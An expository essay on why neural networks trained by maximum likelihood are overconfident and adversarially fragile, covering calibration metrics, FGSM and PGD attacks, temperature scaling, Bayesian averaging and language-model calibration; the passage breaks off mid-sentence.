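# Overconfidence and adversarial fragility in neural networks trained by maximum likelihood, and whether Bayesian methods cure them

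## Maximum likelihood, calibration, adversarial examples and Bayesian averaging

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible label. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which a modern network often has millions. Training usually produces one setting of the weights, chosen to make the labels in the training data as probable as possible. Networks trained this way are often overconfident, meaning that their probabilities are higher than their accuracy justifies. They are also often fragile, meaning that an attacker can change the answer by altering the input too slightly for a person to notice. A finite set of training data is compatible with many settings of the weights, which give different predictions on new inputs. Bayesian methods keep many of these settings and average their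 predictions. The question is whether this averaging fixes either problem.

### Training by maximum likelihood

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p(y=k\mid x,w)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

$x$ is the input, $y$ the label and $w$ the weights. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 0.87 but doesn't change the prediction, so a network can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

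The likelihood of a setting of the weights is the probability that the network gives to all the training labels together. If the examples are independent, that is a product with one factor per example. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximise into a loss to minimise:

$$L(w)=-\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w,x_i,y_i),\qquad \ell(w,x,y)=-\log p(y\mid x,w)$$

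This is the cross-entropy loss. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the weights that minimise the loss are the ones that maximise the likelihood. An example adds 0.11 to the sum if its true label gets probability 0.9, 0.69 if the label gets 0.5, and 4.6 if it gets 0.01.

The loss alone does not explain overconfidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) cites the standard result that expected cross-entropy over the whole population the data come from reaches its minimum only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. But training uses a finite sample, which a large network can fit almost completely.

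Practitioners often add a penalty on large weights, $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, called weight decay. It corresponds to a prior in which each weight follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The negative logarithm of this prior is $\lVert w\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so when $\lambda=1/2\sigma^2$ the penalised loss is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of likelihood times prior. Minimising it finds the peak of the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data, as Farquhar notes in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022). The prior changes which weights are chosen, but the network still predicts from a point estimate, a single set of weights. Adding a prior is therefore not enough to make a method Bayesian in the sense used here, which requires averaging predictions over the posterior.

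### Calibration and how to measure it

A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain is calibrated if it rains on 60% of such days. For a classifier with answer $\hat y$ and confidence $\hat p$, Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat y=y\mid \hat p=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p\in[0,1]$$

Calibration is defined over the inputs a network receives in use, so it depends on those inputs as well as on the network. A network calibrated on one hospital's scans may be poorly calibrated on another's if the images look different, even if the relation between image and diagnosis is the same. Statisticians call such a change in the inputs covariate shift.

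Calibration matters to people who act on forecasts. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by leaving it at home on a wet one. If they know the true probability of rain, their best rule is to carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 0.1. If they know only a calibrated forecast, applying the same rule to the forecast is still the best they can do.

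To see how far a network falls short, researchers sort its test predictions into bins by confidence and plot the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. On this reliability diagram a calibrated network follows the diagonal and an overconfident one falls below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

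where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are its accuracy and its average confidence. Take 200 predictions, 100 of them at confidence 0.9 with 80 right and 100 at 0.6 with 60 right. The gap is 0.1 in one bin and zero in the other, each bin holds half the predictions, and the ECE is 0.05.

A network can have a low ECE without being useful. Gopalan and Hu point out that a forecaster who always predicts the average label is perfectly calibrated. ECE is also an average, so a model of disease risk may be calibrated over all patients but badly wrong for those with a rare medical history. The usual version of ECE measures calibration only for the top label. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, warns that this can matter when a less likely outcome would be severe.

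Binning can also conceal miscalibration, because, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes, opposite errors can cancel out within a bin. Suppose a network makes 50 predictions at confidence 0.82, of which 46 are right, and 50 at 0.98, of which 44 are right. Its confidence is 0.10 too low for the first group and 0.10 too high for the second. In a single bin from 0.8 to 1, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is zero. Splitting that bin at 0.9 raises the ECE to 0.10.

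Measuring calibration error without bins does not help much. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, two inputs are equally common, one always with label 0 and the other always with label 1. A forecast of 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. Changing the forecasts to 0.499 and 0.501 if anything improves them, but it raises the exact calibration error from zero to 0.499. According to Lane, the measured ECE of a network of fixed quality falls as the test set grows. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes binned estimates as biased and highly sensitive to how they are implemented. A small difference in ECE between two methods therefore means little unless both were measured on the same test data with the same bins, and even then it should be reported with accuracy or test cross-entropy.

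### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Calibration concerns inputs as they naturally come. An attacker chooses the input. Given a correctly labelled example $(x,y)$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(w,x+\delta,y)$$

The bound limits the change in each pixel to at most $\varepsilon$. The changed input is an adversarial example if the network now gives a wrong answer, and the loss is a smooth substitute for that yes-or-no outcome. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common bound is 8/255, or eight steps on a pixel's brightness scale.

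The quickest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\,\ell(w,x,y)\bigr)$$

Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. FGSM holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. Each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon$, so if the loss were a linear function of the input, changing every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss would increase it the most. In the paper that introduced FGSM, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images at an average confidence of 97.6%, with $\varepsilon=0.25$ on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with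 pixel values between 0 and 1. Such results could lead one to suspect that overconfidence and adversarial fragility have a common cause.

Real networks are not linear, and many small steps do better than one large one. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, repeats

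$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\bigl(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(w,x^{t},y))\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ clips every pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. The attacker can start from several random points inside the bound and keep the worst result. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out rare, isolated points with a far higher loss.

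Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\Bigl[\arg\max_k\,p(k\mid x_i+\delta,w)=y_i\ \text{ for all } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\Bigr]$$

Nobody can check every allowed change to an input on a network of useful size, so researchers attack the network and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defences, stresses that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a network gets 90 of 100 clean images right and an attack breaks 50 of those, robust accuracy is at most 40%, and a better attack may lower that bound to 5%. An attack proves that the network is vulnerable on the inputs it breaks, but the others may have survived only because the attack was weak. Randomness makes gradients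 noisy and standard attacks less effective, so the benchmark admits only networks whose computation is deterministic. This rule excludes any Bayesian method that draws fresh weights for each prediction.

Croce and colleagues also found that the robust networks in their collection were significantly underconfident, and worse calibrated as a result. Improving either robustness or calibration therefore need not improve the other.

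### Averaging over the weights

Bayesian inference starts from a prior $p(w)$ and uses the data to turn it into the posterior:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal D)},\qquad p(\mathcal D)=\int p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

The likelihood $p(\mathcal D\mid w)$ is the same quantity that ordinary training maximises. The difference comes at prediction time. Instead of using the best $w$, the Bayesian averages the predicted probabilities of all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

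$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m)$$

This is the Bayesian model average, and the sum on the right approximates it with $M$ settings drawn from the posterior.

Averaging also lets a user tell two kinds of doubt apart. Entropy, written $\mathcal H$, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, split the entropy of the averaged prediction as follows:

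$$\mathcal H\bigl(\mathbb E_w[p(y\mid x,w)]\bigr)=\mathbb E_w\bigl[\mathcal H(p(y\mid x,w))\bigr]+\mathcal I(y;w)$$

The expected entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the labels themselves. The mutual information $\mathcal I$ represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model. If two equally plausible networks both give each of two classes a probability of 0.5, the total entropy is 0.69, all of it expected entropy. If one network instead gives class A a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and the total still 0.69, but the expected entropy is 0.06 and the mutual information 0.64, because each network is nearly certain of a different class. For a point estimate the mutual information is always zero, because there is only one model. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cautions that mutual information values are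 not always comparable with the epistemic uncertainty that other methods report.

The integrals have no closed form for neural networks, so every practical method approximates them. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density and records the positions it visits. If HMC runs long enough, it yields samples from the true posterior, but this takes an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) report that one sample takes up to tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they spread the work over 512 specialised processors.

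Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and searches for the member closest to the posterior as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units during both training and prediction, and averages the predictions from several passes. The Laplace approximation finds the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian around it, narrow in directions where the loss curves sharply and wide where it is flat.

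Deep ensembles are several networks trained in the ordinary way from different starting points, with their predicted probabilities averaged at the end. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they specify no explicit posterior density, while Izmailov and colleagues see a natural Bayesian interpretation in which the members represent separate peaks of the posterior. Whether a success for ensembles counts as a success for Bayesian averaging depends on which description one accepts.

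### Three views of the cure

On the optimistic view, overconfidence and adversarial fragility both arise from ignoring uncertainty about the weights. Where plausible networks disagree, their average prediction is less extreme than the most confident individual predictions, so averaging should lower confidence where it is unwarranted. If adversarial examples lie away from the training data, plausible networks should disagree about them too, so averaging might resist the attack or at least help flag the input as doubtful. Feng and colleagues describe a growing body of work that starts from the premise that Bayesian networks are inherently robust in this way.

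They themselves reject it, after breaking Bayesian networks with simple attacks, including networks sampled by HMC. Goodfellow and colleagues held much earlier that model averaging does not significantly reduce vulnerability. More recently, *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) supported the sceptical view by showing that small changes to the input could distort a variational network's uncertainty estimates, which were meant to serve as a warning. On calibration, sceptics argue instead that corrections applied after training may do as well and need less computation.

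Others reply that nobody has tested Bayesian averaging properly. The guarantees of Bayes' rule assume a prior that expresses real beliefs and an exact posterior. Farquhar writes that for models as complicated as neural networks, researchers do not know what their stated priors mean. Izmailov and colleagues reported in 2021 that, to their knowledge, none of the less computationally demanding approximations had been compared directly with the true posterior on practical networks and datasets. A disappointing result could therefore come from the prior or the approximation rather than from Bayesian averaging itself. This defence can excuse any failure, so it is convincing only when its proponents can name a prior or an inference method that would change the result.

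## How likelihood training produces overconfident predictions

Expected cross-entropy over the whole population is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, which are calibrated. The overconfidence of networks trained on cross-entropy must therefore come from how training differs from minimising this expectation. Training uses a finite sample, a large network can fit that sample completely, and the optimiser can keep changing the weights long after the network gets every training answer right.

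### Larger networks and worse calibration

In the best-known study, from 2017, Guo and colleagues trained the leading image classifiers of the time on six datasets, along with several text classifiers, and measured ECE with 15 bins. Most results fell between 4% and 10%. The contrast between networks was starkest on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85%, while a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%. The ResNet was far more accurate, with a test error of 27.8% against LeNet's 44.9%, but the increase in confidence was even larger than the increase in accuracy.

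They then varied the design one feature at a time. Adding layers to a ResNet, or more filters to each layer, raised the ECE substantially even where it reduced classification error. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. More weight decay improved calibration, even well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues reported that miscalibration goes with high capacity and weak regularisation, but did not claim to have shown what causes it.

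Their most informative experiment followed a single network through training. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), a planned cut in the learning rate lowered both test error and test cross-entropy. Afterwards the cross-entropy rose again, while the error fell from 29% to 27%. The network's probabilities were overfitting even as its answers improved, so a researcher who tracked only the error rate would have missed the problem.

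### Why the logits keep growing

Take a classifier with two classes, and let the margin $m$ be the logit of the true label minus the logit of the other one. The loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the margin is positive when the answer is right. Suppose the network gets every training example right, and multiply all its logits by a number $c$:

$$L(c)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\bigl(1+e^{-c\,m_i}\bigr),\qquad m_i>0$$

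Every term shrinks as $c$ grows, so larger logits always lower the training loss. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite weights minimise it.

On test data the network makes mistakes, and a mistake becomes more expensive as the logits grow. Suppose every test margin has size 8 and 5% of the answers are wrong, so that their margin is −8. The average test loss is

$$0.95\,\log(1+e^{-8})+0.05\,\log(1+e^{8})\approx 0.40$$

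With a margin of 8 on every example, the network's confidence is 0.9997, but its test accuracy is 0.95. Almost all the test loss comes from the wrong answers, each of which adds about 8 to the sum. The common margin that minimizes the test loss is $\log(0.95/0.05)=2.94$, which gives a confidence of 0.95, matching the accuracy, and a test loss of 0.20. But if the network gets every training example right, raising the margin from 2.94 to 8 lowers the training loss from 0.05 to 0.0003. Training therefore raises the margin, even though this doubles the test loss to 0.40.

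Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast this happens. They studied a linear classifier trained by gradient descent without regularisation, on data that some linear boundary separates perfectly. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ points in the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The training loss falls roughly as $1/t$ and the size of the weights grows as $\log t$. If the widest-gap boundary misclassifies even one example in a validation set (data kept out of training to check progress), the validation loss eventually grows as $\log t$ too.

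The proof covers linear classifiers and, under restrictive conditions, a single layer of a deep network. But Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a whole convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation:

| Epoch | Size of weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
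| 2000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

They concluded that a rising validation loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and advised practitioners to use the error rate to decide when to stop training. This advice is sensible for someone who only needs the label, but a doctor who uses the probability to decide whether to order another test would be better off with the model from epoch 50 than the one from epoch 4000.

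Labelling mistakes add to the problem, because a network that fits the training set completely also fits the wrong labels with high confidence. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) lists noisy labels, scarce data and classes of very unequal size among the causes of miscalibration. Wang describes focal loss as one remedy. It gives less weight to examples whose true label already has a high probability. In Wang's illustration, a classifier trained with focal loss was much better calibrated than one trained with cross-entropy, at nearly the same accuracy (83.4% against 83.8%).

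### Temperature scaling

If the trouble lies mostly in the scale of the logits, a single number can correct it. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a softmax temperature $T$ after training:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The practitioner keeps the weights fixed and picks the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data. A $T$ above 1 softens the probabilities without changing the predicted labels or the accuracy. In the example above, $T=8/2.94=2.72$ returns every margin to its best size and the test loss to 0.20.

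On real networks the correction worked almost as well. These are four of the cases that Guo and colleagues reported:

| Network and data | Test error | ECE before | ECE after | Test loss before | Test loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 4.85% | 2.02% | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 22.3% | 5.48% | 1.86% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
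| Word-averaging network, 20 News | 20.1% | 8.02% | 4.11% | 0.79 | 0.74 |

In the CIFAR-100 rows, the badly calibrated ResNet had a lower test loss than LeNet even before scaling, because its gain in accuracy outweighed its excess confidence. After scaling, it also had the lower ECE. The larger network had learned more about the images, and its probabilities were wrong mainly because they were too extreme.

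More flexible corrections did no better. Matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the logits, raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49% because it has many parameters and overfitted the small held-out set. When Guo and colleagues fitted a separate factor for each class, the factors were nearly equal.

Temperature scaling has limits. It repairs calibration completely in the worked example only because all the margins have the same size. A single temperature can't correct a network that is overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs. On 20 News, a collection of news articles, about half the measured calibration error remained after scaling. The method also assumes that the held-out data resemble the data the network will receive in use, so covariate shift can make the chosen temperature wrong.

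### Overconfidence without memorisation

Growing logits could suggest that overconfidence is purely a disease of networks large enough to memorise their training data. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved otherwise for logistic regression, which is in effect a network with one layer and two classes. They chose conditions that favour it. The labels really do come from a logistic model, with a true weight vector $w_\star$, and there are many more examples ($n$) than weights ($d$). The maximum likelihood estimate $\hat w$ is overconfident all the same. For any stated probability $p$ between 0.5 and 1,

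$$p-P\bigl(y=1\mid \hat f(x)=p\bigr)\;\to\;C_p\,\frac dn+o\!\left(\frac dn\right),\qquad C_p>0$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the fitted probability that $y=1$, and $n$ and $d$ grow together in a fixed ratio. With twice as many examples per weight, the excess confidence roughly halves, but it doesn't change sign.

The reason is geometric. With a finite sample, $\hat w$ points in a slightly wrong direction, at some angle $\theta$ to $w_\star$. For Gaussian inputs, which the proof assumes, the true logit of an example with estimated logit $z$ is distributed as

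$$\frac{\lVert w_\star\rVert}{\lVert\hat w\rVert}\cos\theta\;z+\lVert w_\star\rVert\sin\theta\;Z$$

with $Z$ a standard normal variable. Because $\cos\theta$ is below 1, the true logit is on average closer to zero than the estimated one, even if $\hat w$ has exactly the right length. The random term lowers the true frequency further, since the sigmoid curve flattens as it rises, and a logit that is too low by some amount loses more probability than one that is too high by the same amount gains. If both vectors have length 2 and $\cos\theta=0.95$, examples to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 have a true frequency of about 0.87. If $\hat w$ is also too long, the gap widens.

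Maximum likelihood does not always produce overconfidence. Bai and colleagues constructed a replacement for the sigmoid, with a matching loss, that makes the fitted model underconfident at some probabilities. And if $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely under classical theory. Bai and colleagues' theorem covers only unregularised estimates, and they note that penalising large weights will generally reduce the calibration error. Their experiments on real data suggest that the result holds beyond Gaussian inputs.

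### Confidence far from the training data

Calibration on test data tells a user little about inputs unlike any in the training set. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied what happens there. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from ReLUs divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. Take an input $x$ and scale it up to $\alpha x$. For large enough $\alpha$ the scaled input enters a region that it never leaves, and there the logit of class $k$ is

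$$z_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,v_k^{\top}x+a_k$$

The differences between the logits then grow in proportion to $\alpha$, unless two classes have the same $v_k$, and the confidence tends to 1 for almost every direction $x$. Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because it divides the differences by a constant and they still grow without limit.

The theorem needs an unbounded input space, whereas pixel values are bounded. But Hein and colleagues found high confidence without scaling images very far. When they scaled up images of random noise, the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and only 1.5 for an MNIST network. On images with valid pixel values, the same CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.80 for photographs of house numbers and 0.83 for smoothed noise, though neither belongs to any of its ten classes. When they adjusted the noise to maximise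 confidence, the average rose to 1.00.

Maximum likelihood is not solely responsible for this overconfidence, because the theorem depends on the shape of the function and holds whatever loss produced the weights. Hein and colleagues also proved that a network trained with cross-entropy gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data if its logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points. For ReLU networks, they added a loss term that penalises confidence on noise and on the worst-case images near it. This reduced the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise to 0.10, which is an even spread over ten classes, with no loss of accuracy. The network still became certain when they scaled up the noise by a large enough factor (the median was 45). An average of several networks can stay uncertain if they become sure of different classes, which is one reason to consider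 Bayesian methods.

### Later image classifiers

Capacity alone does not seem to produce overconfidence, since the larger networks built after 2017 are not uniformly worse calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. These included the Vision Transformer, which applies an architecture from language processing to patches of an image, and MLP-Mixer, which uses only simple fully connected layers. Both remained better calibrated after temperature scaling.

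Network size affected calibration, but less than the earlier work had suggested. On ordinary test images, larger networks in most families had lower error but slightly higher ECE. On images that differed from the training data, the larger networks were better calibrated. At equal accuracy, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of ResNets, and changing the size of the BiT network did not close the gap.

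More data did not explain the difference either. The BiT networks were pretrained on a large labelled collection and then trained further on ImageNet. Increasing the pretraining collection from 1.3 million to 300 million images made them more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. For one of the smaller BiT networks, the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85% with the smallest collection, 1.82% with the middle one and 1.85% with the largest. Longer training made networks more accurate and somewhat worse calibrated, as we would expect from the growing-logit account. Minderer and colleagues speculated that architecture explains the difference, since the two best-calibrated families don't use convolutions.

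### When minimising the loss is enough

A proper loss is one whose expected value is lowest at the true probability, as with cross-entropy and squared error. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, asked when minimising one gives a calibrated model even though the model is far from the truth. For a strictly proper loss and two classes, they showed that a predictor $f$ is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function $\kappa$ applied to its output lowers the expected loss:

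$$\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(y,f(x))\bigr]\le\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(y,\kappa(f(x)))\bigr]\quad\text{for every }\kappa:[0,1]\to[0,1]$$

Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for a group of inputs of which only 60% are positive. Its cross-entropy on them is 0.696, and replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers it to 0.673. This kind of adjustment can improve any miscalibrated model, so a model it cannot improve is calibrated, even if it is otherwise poor. Błasiok and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the calibration error is small if and only if gentle adjustments of the output can reduce the loss only a little.

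Deep networks should be able to find these improvements during training, because a few extra layers are enough to compute $\kappa$. Logistic regression may not be able to find them. In their example, the two classes are equally common, with class 0 inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1 and class 1 inputs between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below the overlap, 0.5 within it and 1 above it. The best logistic curve has a slope of about 1.45, so it gives 0.81 at $x=1$, which is far too high just inside the overlap and too low just outside it. This error remains even with unlimited data, so here it comes from too little capacity.

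The condition concerns the loss on the whole population, whereas training minimizes the loss on a sample. Błasiok and colleagues use this distinction to explain why calibration improved between generations of models. The image classifiers of 2017 fitted small datasets completely, so their training loss was a poor guide to their test loss. Later models train on so much data that the two losses are almost the same. This explanation is heuristic, and the BiT results don't support its simplest form. They don't refute it either, because all the BiT networks were fine-tuned on the same ImageNet images, whatever their pretraining data.

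### Language models

Language models provide a cleaner test. In pretraining, they learn by maximum likelihood to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Many models see each passage only once, so every passage is new to them and the training loss is close to the test loss. By the argument of Błasiok and colleagues, such models should be well calibrated.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models, which have had only pretraining, are calibrated even for the meaning of their answers. They sampled many responses to each question and had another model reduce each one to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They took the share of responses giving the most common answer as the model's confidence. Across four question sets and models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, this confidence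 closely matched accuracy when base models replied in a word or a sentence.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result by the same easy improvements. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time to questions on which that answer is right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the loss. To make this change, the model must predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. When a model reasons step by step, its answer depends on text it has not written yet, and even base models lost their calibration in this setting. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that calibration is equivalent to having no such improvement left, but their claim that pretraining makes these improvements rests partly on assumption.

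Most people use models that have also been through instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. The increase in ECE varied widely between models. It rose from 5.7% to 8.0% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and from 6.2% to 38.4% for the smallest Gemma 3 model tested. These figures count the probabilities of all four options, so they are not comparable with the top-label figures for image classifiers.

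The chat format added another 2.7 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models whether an answer was correct, presenting the same answer either as the model's own or as the user's. On average, the models rated the answer 15.8 points more likely to be correct when it was presented as their own. Larger logits on separable data don't explain that difference, because the question and answer were the same in both cases.

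Some of the overconfidence may come from objectives other than likelihood. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that people, or a reward model imitating them, rate highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that reward models often give confident responses higher scores, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so optimising for benchmark scores rewards guessing.

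But instruction tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses by maximum likelihood. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that this stage makes models overconfident on MMLU even without RLHF. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a related failure when models had to produce random answers with stated frequencies. Base models were unreliable at this, and instruction-tuned models were worse, including a Mistral model whose published training involved no RLHF. A Qwen model trained on trillions of additional tokens, without instructions, was no worse than its base model.

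The same loss can thus have opposite effects on different data. Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than pretraining, and they look quite different from exam questions, so even a model perfectly calibrated on its fine-tuning data might still be miscalibrated on MMLU. The 2025 paper tested label smoothing as a remedy, which gives the correct label a target slightly below 1 and divides the remainder among the other labels. In the two-class example above, a target of 0.95 would make the training loss lowest at a margin of 2.94, so minimizing the loss would no longer make the logits grow indefinitely. In the fine-tuning experiments, label smoothing reduced calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy.

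### How far maximum likelihood is to blame

Maximising the likelihood exactly contributes to overconfidence. If a network can separate its training data, no finite weights maximise the likelihood, and its confidence in every prediction approaches 1 as training pushes the likelihood towards its upper limit. Practitioners avoid this by stopping early or penalising large weights. The results of Guo and colleagues suggest that tuning the penalty for accuracy alone makes it too weak for good calibration.

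But temperature scaling is also a maximum likelihood method. It chooses the $T$ that makes the held-out labels most probable, and this removes most of the calibration error. Maximum likelihood works well for fitting one number to thousands of fresh examples, but leads to overconfidence when millions of weights are fitted to examples that the network can memorise. The good calibration of base language models is consistent with this reading, since they have billions of weights but rarely see the same text twice.

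Bai and colleagues proved that logistic regression is overconfident even when the model is correct and there is too much data to memorise, because a point estimate ignores the error in the direction of its weight vector. Averaging over weights is meant to account for that error. The effect shrinks as data accumulate, though, and we can't tell from a theorem about one layer how much of a deep network's overconfidence has the same cause.

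A test of whether Bayesian averaging improves calibration should compare it with a point estimate after temperature scaling. Better calibration than the unscaled network proves little, because temperature scaling can achieve that too by fitting a single number in a fraction of a second.

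## Why small changes to an input can alter a network's answer

Temperature scaling removes most of a network's overconfidence. Nobody has found such a simple fix for adversarial examples, and researchers still disagree about their cause. If adversarial examples arise only from one particular setting of the weights, other plausible settings should not share them, and averaging predictions across settings should help. If they come from the data or the architecture, most plausible networks will make the same mistakes.

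### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make a classifier $f$ give an image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\min_r \lVert r\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The exact answer is too hard to compute for a neural network, so they approximated it with a standard optimiser. This worked for every network and image they tried. They got AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, to label a set of imperceptibly altered photographs "ostrich". On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

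Many of these changes also fooled other networks. Images altered to fool one two-layer network fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, whereas somewhat larger random noise never did. Some altered images transferred even when the two networks had learned from separate halves of the training data. Two training runs give two different point estimates, so shared mistakes are a first sign that the problem is not specific to either one. This evidence is partial, since about four-fifths of the images in the first comparison did not transfer.

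### Small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets that random sampling almost never hits. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler account a year later. Take a linear classifier with two classes and logit $w^\top x$, and let an attacker add a change $\eta$ of at most $\varepsilon$ to each input. The most the logit can move is

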